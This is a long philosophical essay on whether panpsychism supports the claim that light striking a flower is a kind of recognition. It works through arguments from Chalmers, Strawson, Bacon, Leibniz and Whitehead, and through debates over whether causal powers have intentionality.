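# Panpsychism and whether light striking a flower is a form of recognition

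## What panpsychism says and what the flower claim adds

Panpsychism is the view that mind or experience of some kind is a fundamental feature of the physical world and exists wherever there is matter. Fundamental here means that nothing more basic explains it, much as physicists take electric charge as a given. The idea is very old. Thales credited magnets with minds because they can move, Leibniz thought that the world consisted of simple perceiving units (his "monads"), and many leading thinkers of the nineteenth century, including William James, held some version of it. Most Western philosophers lost interest from the 1930s, but a growing minority returned to it towards the end of the twentieth century, after physicalists had failed to produce a satisfying account of consciousness.

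Some panpsychists, and some people with similar views, go further and count ordinary physical interactions as a simple kind of perception, computation or recognition. On this view, sunlight landing on a petal is a kind of recognition, even if no animal or person is there to perceive the flower.

Taken literally, "panpsychism" means that everything has a mind, but most panpsychists don't believe that. In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2013) says they need not think that the number two, the Eiffel Tower or the city of Canberra has a mind. He defines panpsychism as the view that some fundamental physical entities are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be a quark or a photon, for example. Philip Goff, William Seager and Sean Allen-Hermanson similarly write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* that a rock's smallest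 parts may have experience while the rock has none. A panpsychist can therefore deny that a petal feels anything.

### Experience, thought, perception and recognition

The word "mind" covers several things, each of which can occur without the others. A thing has experience if there is something it is like to be that thing, and a state is an experience if there is something it is like to be in it, as with toothache. Cognition is thinking, such as believing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. Perceiving is sensing something as an object distinct from oneself or, on other accounts, as constant through changing stimulation, as when a diner sees a white plate as white even under a yellow lamp. Recognition is classifying something as of a kind, or as met before, in a way that could be mistaken. A commuter can recognise her umbrella in a rack, but she can also mistake somebody else's for her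 own.

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, counts the ability to discriminate, categorise and react to stimuli among the "easy" problems, which the ordinary methods of cognitive science seem able to solve. He calls the question of why any of this comes with experience the hard problem. On that division, recognition belongs with the easy problems, while panpsychism is an answer to the hard one.

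The same division separates two forms of panpsychism. Panexperientialism holds that experience, but not thought, is everywhere, while pancognitivism holds that thought or cognition is everywhere as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, pancognitivism has had some defenders, but analytic philosophers now take only panexperientialist views seriously. Keith Turausky's *Contemporary Panpsychism* likewise describes the current view as a claim about bare subjective experience, not about belief, desire or cognition, and adds that some versions limit experience to living systems or to systems that process information. There is at least one recent exception, Carlos Montemayor, who argued in 2019 for making attention and rationality fundamental in place of consciousness, as the entry's *Notes to Panpsychism* mentions. But most academic panpsychists today assert only that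 experience is everywhere, so the claim that a petal recognises light goes beyond theirs.

### Two arguments for panpsychism

One argument for panpsychism starts from a gap in physics. Physicists describe what matter does. For example, a thing with mass resists acceleration and attracts other masses. Chalmers points out that this describes the role mass plays but not what plays it. Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington both made the point in 1927. Panpsychists add that we do seem to know something about what matter is in itself in our own brains, because there it involves experience. Goff argues that the simplest guess is that the rest of matter is like that too. Some philosophers reply that there is no gap to fill, since an electron just is what it is disposed to do. Their critics answer that if every disposition is a disposition to produce some further disposition, nobody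 ever learns the nature of anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this regress as a serious problem. Even so, the argument may establish less than panpsychists want. In a passage quoted in the philosopher Galen Strawson's *Realistic Monism* (2006), Russell concluded only that physics cannot show whether the physical world differs in intrinsic character from the world of mind. Panpsychists need an appeal to simplicity to get from there to experience everywhere, and a single known case is little evidence for that generalization.

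The other argument is that experience could not arise from what wholly lacks it. Strawson contrasts experience with liquidity. No single water molecule is liquid, but anyone who knows how the molecules slide past one another can see why many of them together make a liquid, because the explanation uses only related notions such as shape, size, charge and motion. Nothing similar takes us from matter without any experience to a toothache, so if matter had none, the appearance of experience would be a miracle each time it happened. Strawson concludes that at least some basic particles already have experience. Going from some to all is a smaller step. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature* reconstructs it, a world split between experiencing and non-experiencing particles would be arbitrary. Thomas Nagel's earlier version of the argument, from 1979, started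 from the premise that the matter in our bodies is nothing special and could have come from anywhere. That premise would extend the conclusion from brains to petals. There are two well-known replies. One is that matter may have some unknown property that is not itself experience but explains it, a view called panprotopsychism. The other is the combination problem, which Goff, a fellow sympathiser, raises in his reply to Strawson, *Experiences Don't Sum*. He doubts that panpsychists can explain how many tiny experiences make up one large one, and if they can't, panpsychism also leaves the appearance of our experience unexplained.

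### Three things that happen when light meets a flower

"Light strikes a flower" can describe at least three quite different events.

A pigment molecule in a petal absorbs an arriving photon if the photon has the right energy. An electron in the molecule then moves to a higher energy level, and the energy is soon lost, mostly as heat. Photons of other energies pass through or scatter back out, and the light that comes back gives the petal its colour. Whether a particular molecule absorbs a particular photon need not affect anything else in the plant.

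Plants also have receptor proteins. When one of these absorbs light, it changes state and starts a chain of chemical signals that can change how the plant grows. For example, a stem may grow faster on its shaded side and so bend towards the window. In *What if absolutely everything is conscious?*, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2024) uses this example to try to make her readers question what they thought they knew about their own minds.

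When light from a petal enters a bee's eye, the bee's nervous system distinguishes the flower from the leaves, and the bee lands. It can later return to flowers of the same kind, and it can be wrong about which flowers those are. Oddly, the bee sees the petal by the light the petal did not absorb.

Hardly anyone needs a metaphysical theory to believe that the bee recognises something. Whether the plant does is harder to say, and people disagree about it for reasons that have little to do with panpsychism. The flower claim is surprising because it extends recognition to the pigment molecule, which has no receptor, response or nervous system.

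### From light to recognition in five steps

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one piece. Laid out, it runs like this:

1. The flower changes in a way that depends on the light.
2. Such a change carries information.
3. Lawful transformation of information is computation.
4. Computation is cognition of a simple kind.
5. So light striking a flower is simple recognition.

Step 1 is plain physics, at least for the light that the petal absorbs. Step 2 has a respectable source in Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, which adopts the notion of information that Claude Shannon developed for communication engineering in 1948. For Chalmers, a physical system embodies information when it has a range of distinct states and the differences between them can travel along a causal pathway. A pigment molecule meets these conditions because its state changes when it absorbs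 a photon, and the change has effects, even if only a little warmth.

Chalmers then departs from steps 3 to 5 by proposing that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical aspect and an experiential one. If all information has both, experience is everywhere, and he wonders whether even a thermostat might have a maximally simple experience. He also allows that some further condition might restrict experience to certain kinds of information, and he calls the whole principle extremely speculative. He shares the flower argument's starting point, but his proposal is about experience, and he does not say that the thermostat recognises the temperature.

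Step 3 also has open defenders. *Pancomputationalism* (2025), a critical survey of the idea that everything computes, quotes Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic's statement that "every natural process is computation in a computing universe". It also quotes the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who holds that the universe constantly computes its next state from its present one, and that a desktop computer only makes use of that computation. If they are right, a petal computes whether or not light strikes it.

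Step 4 is the first to mention anything mental. Its natural support is computational functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in implementing the right computation, whatever the material. But step 4 accepts any computation, not only the right one. Step 5 then narrows "cognition" to "recognition", which also needs a reason, because adding two numbers is arguably cognition but doesn't involve recognising anything. Recognition, as defined above, must also be open to mistake, and it is hard to say what would count as a pigment molecule making a mistake about a photon.

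### A second route, through feeling

Another argument, which doesn't rely on computation, starts from the experience of acting and concludes that interaction is, from the inside, a kind of feeling. When someone jerks a hand back from a hot pan, the pain seems to cause the movement, and the person feels it doing so. James wrote in 1911 that if we took such episodes as the model for causation, we would have to ascribe an inner, experiential nature to physical causes as well, and he called the resulting philosophy "pan-psychic". Hedda Hassel Mørch has reworked the argument more recently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she holds, against Hume, that we do experience a necessary connection between cause and effect when we attend to pain and to the effort to avoid it. On this view, a petal's absorption of a photon is, from the inside, a very faint feeling.

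Chalmers suggests something close to this in his 1996 book, according to a review on HedWeb, which reports his view that there may be experience wherever there is causal interaction of any form. The other obvious precursor is Alfred North Whitehead, who used the word "prehension" for one thing's taking account of another, with or without awareness. He was more cautious than his reputation suggests. In the sympathetic essay *Against Physicalism's Misplaced Concreteness*, footnotes2plato denies that Whitehead's system leads to the claim that electrons are conscious.

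This route has an advantage over the five steps because it starts with experience and so doesn't have to derive it from information. But its generalisation is weak, because all our evidence of felt causation comes from animals with nervous systems and things they want to avoid, and a pigment molecule has neither. Even if the molecule feels something when the photon arrives, being caused by light doesn't make that feeling an experience of light as light, just as a headache caused by red wine isn't a way of recognising red wine.

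### Panpsychism without recognition, and recognition without panpsychism

Neither conclusion follows from the other. This is unsurprising, since the five steps contain no premise about experience and the two arguments for panpsychism contain no premise about information or computation.

Suppose panpsychism is true and every electron in the petal has some experience. Chalmers expects a quark's experience to be far simpler than seeing red, which is far simpler than a train of thought. There is no sign that experience this simple sorts light into kinds, let alone that it could sort light wrongly. The electrons would also have experience in the dark. Light might change what their experience is like, but panpsychism doesn't imply that this change is a classification. It also doesn't imply that the flower is a subject that could recognise the light, since only the particles might have experience.

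The argument from the gap in physics gives the flower claim especially little support. Its premise is that physicists already describe what matter does, including how it absorbs photons, but not what matter is apart from that. Recognition, as defined above, is something a thing does. If the physical account of absorption includes no act of classifying, adding that the molecule's inner nature is experiential doesn't supply one.

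If panpsychism is false and only certain animals have experience, steps 1 to 4 are unaffected, and a physicalist who accepts them can still go on to step 5. Philosophers of consciousness often imagine a creature physically identical to a human being but without experience. Such a creature would still pick out a friend in a crowd, in the sense of "categorise" that appears on Chalmers's list of easy problems. If recognition is only that, and if it can be simple enough for a pigment molecule to do, then petals recognise light even if only a few animals feel anything.

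A defender of the flower claim might reasonably object that real recognition has to be felt. But they would then need panpsychism to account for the feeling, the five steps to account for the sorting, and a reason to think that the feeling and the sorting belong to the same thing. Chalmers's two-sided view of information comes closest to providing that reason, and he presents it as more of an idea than a theory.

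The less demanding option is to keep the thin sense and drop the claim that feeling is involved. *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2025) considers a similar move for the word "consciousness". It describes a hierarchy that rises through reflexes and models of the body and its surroundings to models of those models, and accepts that people may use "consciousness" for the lowest level alone. Consciousness in that sense is widespread and involves no fundamental experience. The post judges this a pyrrhic victory, because everything people wanted to know about human and animal consciousness would still need explaining under another name.

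## Perception without awareness in Bacon, Leibniz and Whitehead

The idea that lifeless things perceive is much older than talk of information or computation. The English philosopher of science Francis Bacon put it forward in *Sylva Sylvarum*, a collection of experiments and observations he compiled in the 1620s. He wrote that all bodies have perception, although they have no sense. When one body meets another, it makes "a kind of election", taking in what agrees with it and keeping out or expelling what doesn't.

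Bacon's main example is the weather-glass, an early thermometer in which trapped air swells or shrinks with the temperature and so moves a column of water. It detects changes in heat and cold that people miss. As examples of perception at a distance, he gives a magnet that draws iron and naphtha that catches fire from a flame some way off. Shortly before this passage, he mentions that some acids attack gold but not silver, and others silver but not gold.

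Bacon thought that people could use the perceptions of bodies to forecast the weather and to discover things their own senses could not detect. Someone choosing where to build a house, for example, could set matching weather-glasses in different places for the same hours and compare the water levels to see which spot was warmer. Bacon also gave the example of a small red flower that grows in stubble fields, which country people called the wincopipe. If it opened in the morning, they could be sure of a fine day.

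### Would all bodies be alike?

Bacon argues for this in half a sentence, saying that perception must always come before "operation" because otherwise all bodies would be alike to one another. He seems to mean that a magnet, which draws iron but not silver, would treat the two the same way if it didn't register any difference between them, and that every other body would be just as indiscriminate. Bodies obviously aren't indiscriminate, so on this reading they must perceive.

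Bodies do discriminate, but this shows only that what a body does depends on what it meets, which is little more than step 1 of the five-step argument. It doesn't show that an act of perceiving comes first. A kitchen sieve holds back pasta and lets water through because of the size of its holes, with no prior act of perceiving.

Bacon's rule that a perception precedes every operation also leads to a regress. If perceiving the iron means that the iron changes the magnet, then that change is itself an operation, so an earlier perception must precede it, and so on forever. Bacon could stop the regress by allowing that causes produce some changes without a prior perception, but then the magnet's pull on the iron might be one of them.

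Bacon explains some of his examples of perception by physical causes that seem to make perception unnecessary. He says that mountains perceive storms sooner than valleys do because storms gather in the layer of air next to the mountain tops. He also says that a candle flame perceives a rising wind before people feel it because flame is easier to move than air.

The weather-glass's sensitivity doesn't amount to recognition either. The water in an open weather-glass also moves with air pressure, which nobody could measure until the 1640s. A fall in pressure therefore looks just like a rise in temperature. A person who confused the two would be making a mistake, but it's hard to find any mistake in the glass, because temperature and pressure together determine the water level.

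### Leibniz on perceiving and noticing

In 1714, Leibniz made a different distinction, between perceiving something and being aware of perceiving it. His monads have no parts, and so no shape or size. He argues in *Principles of Nature and Grace* that two monads can therefore differ only in their inner qualities and actions. The qualities are perceptions, which represent something composite within the simple monad. The actions are "appetitions", or tendencies to pass from one perception to the next. Leibniz calls awareness of a perception "apperception", and William Seager's *Whitehead and the Revival (?) of Panpsychism* quotes his definition of it as "consciousness, or the reflective knowledge of this internal state". For example, a man absorbed in a novel may perceive the rain on the window for an hour but apperceive it only when he looks up.

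Leibniz's *Monadology* contains an argument rather like Bacon's. If simple things did not differ in their qualities, then in a world completely filled with matter each place would only ever receive the equivalent of what it already had, and nothing would distinguish one state of the world from another. This argument is better than Bacon's, partly because it concludes only that simple things differ internally. Leibniz argues by elimination that these differences are perceptions, having already ruled out shape and size. A critic can reasonably ask why a simple thing couldn't have a quality that doesn't represent anything, which is roughly how physicists treat an electron's charge.

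According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz*, Leibniz gave each plant a central, dominant monad, but a "bare" one, which doesn't count as a soul because plants lack sensation. Something in the flower therefore perceives, though it neither senses nor notices anything. But Leibniz also holds that all of a monad's changes come from within, not from external causes, and that God has arranged for its perceptions to match what goes on outside. So for Leibniz, the light striking the flower is neither the perception nor its cause.

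Leibniz also thought that every monad represents the whole universe from its own point of view, so the flower's monad would represent the far side of the Moon as well as the sunlight, only less distinctly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Philosophy of Mind* explains, he denied that shapes and motions could ever account for perception, because a perceiver has to be truly one thing and a quantity of matter isn't. His view therefore gives little support to anyone who wants to derive perception from the physics of absorption.

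### Whitehead's reading of Bacon

Whitehead, an English mathematician who took up a philosophy post at Harvard in his sixties, brought causal contact back into the account of perception. *Whitehead's Radical Notion of Prehension* (Segall, 2025) dates Whitehead's first public use of the word "prehension" to a Harvard lecture on 8 January 1925. A month later he gave the lectures that became *Science and the Modern World*. In them he quoted Bacon's passage at length and said that it expressed a more fundamental truth than the picture physicists went on to adopt, of passive matter with forces acting on it from outside.

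Whitehead took Bacon's "perception" to mean taking account of something, and "sense" to mean cognition. He pointed out that people certainly take account of things without cognition at the time, and can even remember doing so afterwards. For example, someone who notices that the fridge has stopped humming may realise that she had been hearing it all along.

"Perceive" and even "apprehend" suggest knowledge, so Whitehead coined "prehension". He glossed it as "uncognitive apprehension", though he allowed that a prehension can be cognitive too. On his view, a bee that sees a petal prehends it, and an event in the petal also prehends the light. But he defined perception as the cognition of prehension. By his definitions, the petal prehends the light but doesn't perceive it, unless someone can show that it also cognises.

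Whitehead's reading also makes Bacon's bodies sound more discerning than they are. He says that a body takes account of the "essential character" of what it perceives, or at least of some element in it. A pigment molecule responds to a photon's energy in the same way whether the photon came from the sun or a bedside lamp, so if it takes account of light at all, it takes account of very little about it.

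Whitehead extended prehension to everything because he agreed with materialists that there should be no arbitrary breaks in nature. He argued that if the human body is a natural event like any other, only unusually complex and stable, then we should be able to learn something about the rest of nature from our own case. Segall quotes a later version, in which Whitehead calls it a sound axiom that we should interpret living bodies by what we know of the rest of the physical universe, but says that the axiom is "double-edged", since the inference also runs the other way. This is a fair point against anyone who treats experience as lying outside nature, but it doesn't settle which features of the body to generalise. Human bodies also digest food, for example, and that doesn't show that electrons do. Whitehead would answer that only the most general features carry over, but the dispute is over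 whether feeling is one of them.

### The petal in three factors

He worked the idea out fully in *Process and Reality* (1929). There the world consists of "actual entities", which are momentary events and not lasting things, and which he also calls "drops of experience". Each is a bundle of prehensions, and every prehension has three factors:

- the subject, which does the prehending;
- the datum, which is what the subject prehends;
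- the subjective form, which is how the subject prehends it.

When thunder frightens a child, the subject is the child's experience at that moment, the datum is the thunder, and the subjective form is fear. If the same thunder delights her brother, the datum is the same but the subjective form is different.

When light strikes a petal, the datum is the arriving light and the subject is a single momentary event in a pigment molecule. The molecule itself is not quite the subject, since it lasts, and neither is the flower, which in Whitehead's scheme is a "nexus", a set of many actual entities linked by their prehensions of one another. The event comes into being by prehending the light along with everything else it inherits. The subjective form is how the event takes the light up. Whitehead lists emotions, valuations, purposes, "adversions", aversions and consciousness as kinds of subjective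 form, and he says that consciousness need not be present. In the petal, one would have to imagine something like a very faint attraction, with no awareness of it.

Whitehead also divides prehensions into positive ones, or "feelings", and negative ones, which exclude their datum from feeling. This division seems to resemble Bacon's embracing and expelling, but it covers more than a petal feeling the light it absorbs and excluding the light it reflects. Whitehead holds that each actual entity has a definite prehension, positive or negative, of every item in its universe. The event in the petal therefore also prehends last week's rain and a great many distant stars. Sunlight may matter more to it than they do, but it prehends all of them.

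The closest published parallel to the flower claim may be in Segall's list of cases to which Whitehead's generalised notion of feeling applies. The list includes an electron spinning in its field, a child absorbing the mood on her mother's face, and "a leaf greening in sunlight". Leaves use receptors and enzymes to turn green in light, so greening is a living plant's response and not just the absorption of light. On Whitehead's stricter account, the feeling would belong to countless events in the leaf, not to the leaf itself.

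Whitehead describes consciousness as the last and greatest of the elements by which an individual selects from the wider world it arose out of. Segall explains that an unconscious feeling can become conscious when someone reflects on it or remembers it. This requires a more complex, comparative feeling, which Whitehead calls a propositional prehension. A proposition in this sense is a way actual things might be related. A commuter who wonders whether the umbrella in the rack is hers is considering a proposition and comparing it with the umbrella in front of her. Whitehead gives no reason to think that an event in a pigment molecule involves anything so complex.

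### Was Whitehead a panpsychist?

As far as Seager knows, Whitehead never called his own view "panpsychism". Seager suggests that Whitehead may have wanted to avoid association with earlier panpsychists such as Gustav Fechner, who had written extravagantly about the consciousness of plants and planets. The other reason Seager suggests is that Whitehead didn't believe consciousness was everywhere. Whitehead used Leibniz's terms "perception" and "apperception" to explain what he meant by prehension, but warned that both were too closely tied to consciousness, which in his doctrine "is not a necessary accompaniment".

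Seager thinks this may be little more than a difference over words. If "consciousness" means awareness of one's own mental states, a dog may have none. But a dog in pain still feels something, which makes it conscious in the ordinary sense. The feelings Whitehead describes are subjective and have a quality, so they would count as conscious in that sense too. He also called each actual entity "a throb of experience". Seager therefore classes him as a panpsychist, and as the foremost one of the twentieth century. Whitehead's core reasons for the view included the argument from the gap in physics. The philosopher David Griffin prefers "panexperientialism" for Whitehead's position and his own. That word is better because Whitehead thought experience was everywhere.

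Some evidence counts against Seager's reading. Whitehead says that "feeling" is a mere technical term for the way an actual entity makes its datum its own, and Segall says that the vast majority of feelings are unconscious. If there is nothing it is like to have an unconscious feeling, then it isn't an experience in the sense that matters to panpsychists. Segall offers unnoticed moods as familiar examples, but people who have such moods are already conscious, so the examples are weak evidence about electrons. Seager's reading is still probably right, because Whitehead praised Leibniz for explaining "what it must be like to be an atom", and that praise would be odd if he thought there was nothing it is like to be one.

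### Causation under another name

One objection is that "prehension" is just a new word for causation. Where physicists say that the light acts on the pigment, Whitehead says that an event in the pigment prehends the light. He lists causation among the things a prehension involves, and Segall describes physical prehension as what allows the past to influence the present.

The complaint seems fair against the 1925 version. Any effect takes account of its cause, in the sense that it would have been different if the cause had been different, and Whitehead did not require taking account to involve cognition. *Subjectivity in the Making*, a study of how his ideas developed, notes that he framed this first theory mainly with natural events in mind.

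By 1929 Whitehead had a reply in his concept of subjective form, which is how an effect takes up its cause from the inside. A causal description gives the cause, the effect and the law connecting them, but it leaves out the subjective form, much as an account of sound waves, eardrums and muscles leaves out a child's fear of thunder.

*The Reformed Subjectivist Principle Revisited* argues that *Process and Reality* contains two incompatible theories of how causation relates to experience, and that Whitehead must have given one of them up. In the draft he prepared for his Gifford Lectures, the datum from which an actual entity begins lay outside the process in which the entity unifies its feelings, so causation came before experience. Later he identified feeling with positive prehension, which brought the datum inside that process. A critic of the earlier theory could accept its account of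 causation without accepting that experience follows. The later theory makes the two inseparable, so a critic who denies the experience must also reject Whitehead's account of causation.

It's hard to say what Whitehead's "subjective form" would be when a pigment absorbs light. It might be how strongly the pigment absorbs and where the energy goes next, but physicists and chemists already measure that. Or it might be what the event is like from the inside, which they leave out, but then the absorption would look the same to them whether or not it had an inside. *Whitehead and Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* responds to the old positivist complaint that no facts of experience bear on the truth of such a system. It replies that W. V. Quine has since undermined the classification of sentences on which the positivists relied. That may answer the charge that Whitehead's system is meaningless,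 but it isn't evidence that a pigment molecule has an inside. For that, he still needs an independent argument for panpsychism.

Whitehead also separates prehension from causation by holding that the past never completely settles what an actual entity becomes, so the entity itself always has something left to decide. On the standard view of quantum physics, a molecule's structure and a photon's energy fix the probability that the molecule will absorb the photon, but nothing fixes in advance whether it will. This doesn't show that the molecule decides, because an outcome can be merely probable without being anyone's decision.

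### Feeling or recognition?

Even if the reply succeeds and an event in the petal does feel the light, recognition would still require the event to classify it. Valuation is the most promising candidate for this, since an event that is drawn to some light and averse to other light is at least sorting it. But to count as classifying, the sorting would also have to be capable of error.

Whitehead's system does contain a kind of standard, because he held that God supplies each actual entity with an "initial aim", which Segall describes as a lure towards what would be most ideal in its situation. An event in a petal could perhaps fall short of its aim, but that isn't the same as taking one thing for another, just as a soufflé that fails to rise hasn't mistaken anything. Besides, few people drawn to the flower claim would want it to depend on God's guidance of pigment molecules.

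Whitehead's account of error suggests that a petal does not recognise light in the full sense. In *Symbolism, Its Meaning and Effect* (1927) he says that direct experience is infallible, because what you have experienced, you have experienced. Mistakes become possible with "symbolic reference", in which one part of an experience prompts beliefs, feelings or actions about another part. A man sees a coloured shape and takes it for a chair. A puppy does the same and jumps onto it. An arrangement of lights and mirrors can deceive us into seeing a chair where there is none. Symbolic reference is recognition in the full sense, and Whitehead says that it relies on sense-perception, which he takes to be mainly a characteristic of more advanced organisms.

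Whitehead says that a tulip turning to the light probably has "the very minimum of sense-presentation". Like every organism, it also experiences "causal efficacy", meaning that it feels its surroundings condition what it does. Since he granted a whole living tulip a feeling of being affected and hardly anything more, he could not consistently grant a single molecule in one of its petals the ability to recognise light.

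In the same lectures, Whitehead uses the phrase "direct recognition" for the kind of knowledge that can't be mistaken. He defines it as conscious recognition, and he thought most prehensions lack consciousness, so the phrase gives little support to the flower claim.

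## Whether causal powers point at things as thoughts do

A petal can feel light, as Whitehead claimed, only if the events in it have inner experience, which nobody can observe. A more recent argument starts from what substances can do, which chemists describe every day. According to this argument, the powers of substances are directed at things, as thoughts are, a feature many philosophers had thought only minds could have.

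That feature is intentionality, a thought's being about something. Despite the name, it has no special connection with intending. A student's dread of an exam is about the exam, and philosophers say that the dread is directed at its object, or points at it. The object need not exist, as when a child looks forward to meeting Father Christmas. In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano claimed that every mental phenomenon has this "direction toward an object" and that no physical phenomenon has anything like it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea that intentionality is the hallmark of the mental shaped much of twentieth-century philosophy of mind.

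Physical powers, also called dispositions, are an awkward case for Brentano. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Similarly, a marigold petal looks yellow because its pigment absorbs blue light, and the pigment already has the power to do this at night, inside the closed bud. If a slug eats the bud before dawn, the pigment may never absorb any blue light. It still had the power to, so the power seems to have been directed at an event that never happened.

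### Five tests

In *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer (1986) used five tests drawn from earlier philosophers to argue that the usual accounts of intentionality fail to separate thoughts from the powers of lifeless objects. In *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, Ullin Place (1996) applied all five to a man who wants an apple and to a pane of glass that is liable to break. George Molnar's unfinished, posthumous book *Powers* (2003) built a theory of causal powers around much the same tests. The marigold pigment can stand in for their examples.

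Directedness is the central test. Just as nobody can say what a fear of lions is without mentioning lions, nobody can say what the pigment's power is without mentioning the absorption of blue light. A chemist could describe the molecule's shape and bonds without mentioning light, but Molnar would say that we can identify the power only by its effect.

The object also need not exist. Someone can want a spaceship even if there are none, and the pigment can have the power to absorb light even if it never does. *Finality Revived* (2014), a handout for a talk at Oxford, points out that some powers, such as mortality, are certain to produce their effects. But there are exceptions among mental states too, since nobody can see an umbrella that isn't there.

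Objects of thought can be indeterminate in a way that real things can't. A man may want an apple without wanting one of any particular size, though any apple he eats will have a size. Similarly, the pigment's power is to absorb blue light, not a particular photon at a particular moment. Molnar adds a case in which the vagueness doesn't come from leaving out details. A radium atom has about a 0.04 per cent chance of decaying within a year, and there is no definite moment when it must decay.

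The remaining two tests concern the sentences people use to describe thoughts. "The forecaster predicts that the drought will break" can be true whether or not the drought breaks. "The cloud-seeding machine is able to make the drought break" can also be true either way, and "the pigment is able to make the petal warmer" can be true whether or not the petal gets warmer. Place thinks this test is of little use, because it doesn't apply naturally to wanting an apple or to being brittle.

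The last test is whether swapping two names for the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. Andrew may believe that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* without believing that Mary Ann Evans did, although they were the same person. Philosophers call such sentences referentially opaque. Molnar claims that descriptions of powers are opaque too. Suppose a florist's van is exactly the blue that the pigment absorbs. On Molnar's view, it doesn't follow that the pigment has a power to absorb light the colour of the van, because the florist could repaint the van green without changing the pigment.

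This is the least convincing of the parallels. As long as the van is blue, the pigment absorbs light of the van's colour, whatever anyone calls it. Andrew makes his mistake because he knows one woman by two names and doesn't realise they belong to the same person, whereas the pigment doesn't know the light by any name. Place tried repeatedly to construct an opaque description of the brittle glass and gave up. *Finality Revived* also finds no physical counterpart to this opacity.

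Place explains the failure by treating opaque sentences as a kind of quotation. A report of what Andrew believes gives roughly what he would say if asked, so the choice of name matters. But if a dog is pleased that Victor is home, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man, then the dog is pleased that the bishop is home. If Place is right, opacity is a sign of language rather than mind, and failing the test is not evidence that the pigment lacks a mind. But he probably goes too far. A dog may bark at its owner in an unfamiliar hat and greet him a moment later by smell, which suggests that a dog can also perceive the same man in two different ways.

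Place combines the three tests that aren't about sentences into one. A state is intentional if it is directed at something that need not exist, or doesn't exist yet, and is therefore still indeterminate. He holds that all powers pass this test and that only powers do. The second claim is doubtful, because someone can think about the Battle of Hastings, which is over, and it isn't obvious which future event that thought is directed at.

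### Minds everywhere, or a different mark of mind

If powers really do pass Brentano's test, then either intentionality isn't what distinguishes minds or every pigment molecule has something mental about it.

Place and Molnar both give up Brentano's thesis. For Place, intentionality is the mark of the dispositional, and it seems unique to minds partly because minds have so many complex powers. Molnar calls the feature "physical intentionality" and says that anyone who infers panpsychism from it has assumed the thesis he is attacking. He admits that he then needs another way to tell minds from matter, and he picks the capacity for consciousness, which he considers the only other serious proposal in the history of philosophy. On his view, the pigment's directedness is no evidence that it feels anything.

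Martin and Pfeifer tried to avoid the choice. They thought the current accounts of intentionality were "a quick road to panpsychism", which they considered absurd, so they concluded that the accounts were wrong. They proposed that minds, unlike simple substances, can be directed at one particular thing and not at an exact duplicate. Water can dissolve any lump of salt, but a widow misses her own husband and would not be consoled by a perfect double. Molnar replied with an imaginary palm-print reader that examines one palm, stores traces of the encounter and afterwards responds to that palm's owner. He argued that it singles out an individual just as well as a person does, but without consciousness. Even if he is right, a pigment molecule differs from his machine because it has no memory and will absorb any photon of the right energy.

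Stephen Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, agreed that talk of physical intentionality suggests panpsychism, and argued that a functionalist account of dispositions has the same advantages without that danger. David Armstrong, a physicalist, gave up irreducible powers and appealed to laws of nature instead. He complained that such powers would put intentionality into "everything there is".

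### Mørch's argument from pain

Few philosophers today take the remaining option, which is to conclude that powers are mental. Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?*, observes that no contemporary panpsychist seems to have defended both the likeness between powers and thoughts and the inference from it to panpsychism, although Leibniz, Schopenhauer and James made arguments of this kind. Her own argument reaches panpsychism from powers by way of feeling. *The Argument for Panpsychism from Experience of Causation*, also by Mørch, sets out its general form:

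1. All physical things have causal powers.
2. We can know, or form any positive idea of, the nature of a causal power only if it is mental.
3. We can know, or form a positive idea of, the nature of physical things' powers.
4. So all physical things have mental properties.

The argument has a long history. Spinoza wrote that if a stone thrown through the air were conscious, it would believe it was flying of its own will, and Schopenhauer added that the stone would be right. Thomas Reid accepted that active power requires a mind but considered panpsychism primitive, so he concluded that God moves inanimate things.

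Premise 2 must pass a test from David Hume, who held that if we really grasped a cause's power, we couldn't conceive of the cause without its effect. We can easily imagine one billiard ball hitting another and the second staying put. Hume pointed out that acts of will fail the test too, because someone can try to raise an arm and find that it doesn't move. Mørch accepts this but thinks that pain may pass the test. She asks readers to imagine, as vividly as they can, stepping on a sharp nail, and then to consider how that feeling could, just because of how it feels, make someone try to get more of it. People do put up with pain, for example when they clean a wound, but she attributes this to other motives.

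Some people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, don't seem to try to avoid pain at all. Mørch replies that their pain probably feels different from ordinary pain. She needs independent evidence for this, because otherwise no case could count against her view.

Mørch also concedes that we may be able to imagine pain with no power at all. She claims that if pain makes people do anything because of how it feels, it makes them try to avoid it. This limits the argument to readers who already believe in real powers, but they are the ones she wants to convince. Some of them appeal to powers to reject the argument from the gap in physics. She answers that feelings are the only such powers anyone understands from the inside. If she is right, replacing hidden natures with powers doesn't remove the case for panpsychism.

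Premise 3 is the weakest. Pigments may have powers whose nature nobody will ever know. Mørch replies that we shouldn't reject a workable theory merely because some inconceivable rival might be true, just as physicists don't abandon general relativity because a better theory might lie beyond human understanding. But general relativity correctly predicts how much the sun bends starlight, while the claim that a pigment's power is a feeling doesn't predict anything about pigments. Without a comparable success, admitting ignorance seems at least as reasonable. Pain is also a strange model for absorption, since pain works by making an animal try to do something, and there is no sign that pigment molecules try to do anything.

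### Is the likeness superficial?

Someone who doubts that powers are real can say that "directed at absorbing blue light" is only a colourful way of saying that if blue light arrived, the pigment would probably absorb some of it. Many such conditionals are true of lifeless things without those things pointing at anything. Molnar replies that powers are real properties and that a conditional can't replace them. But even a real property that is essentially tied to its effect may not be tied to it as a thought is to its object.

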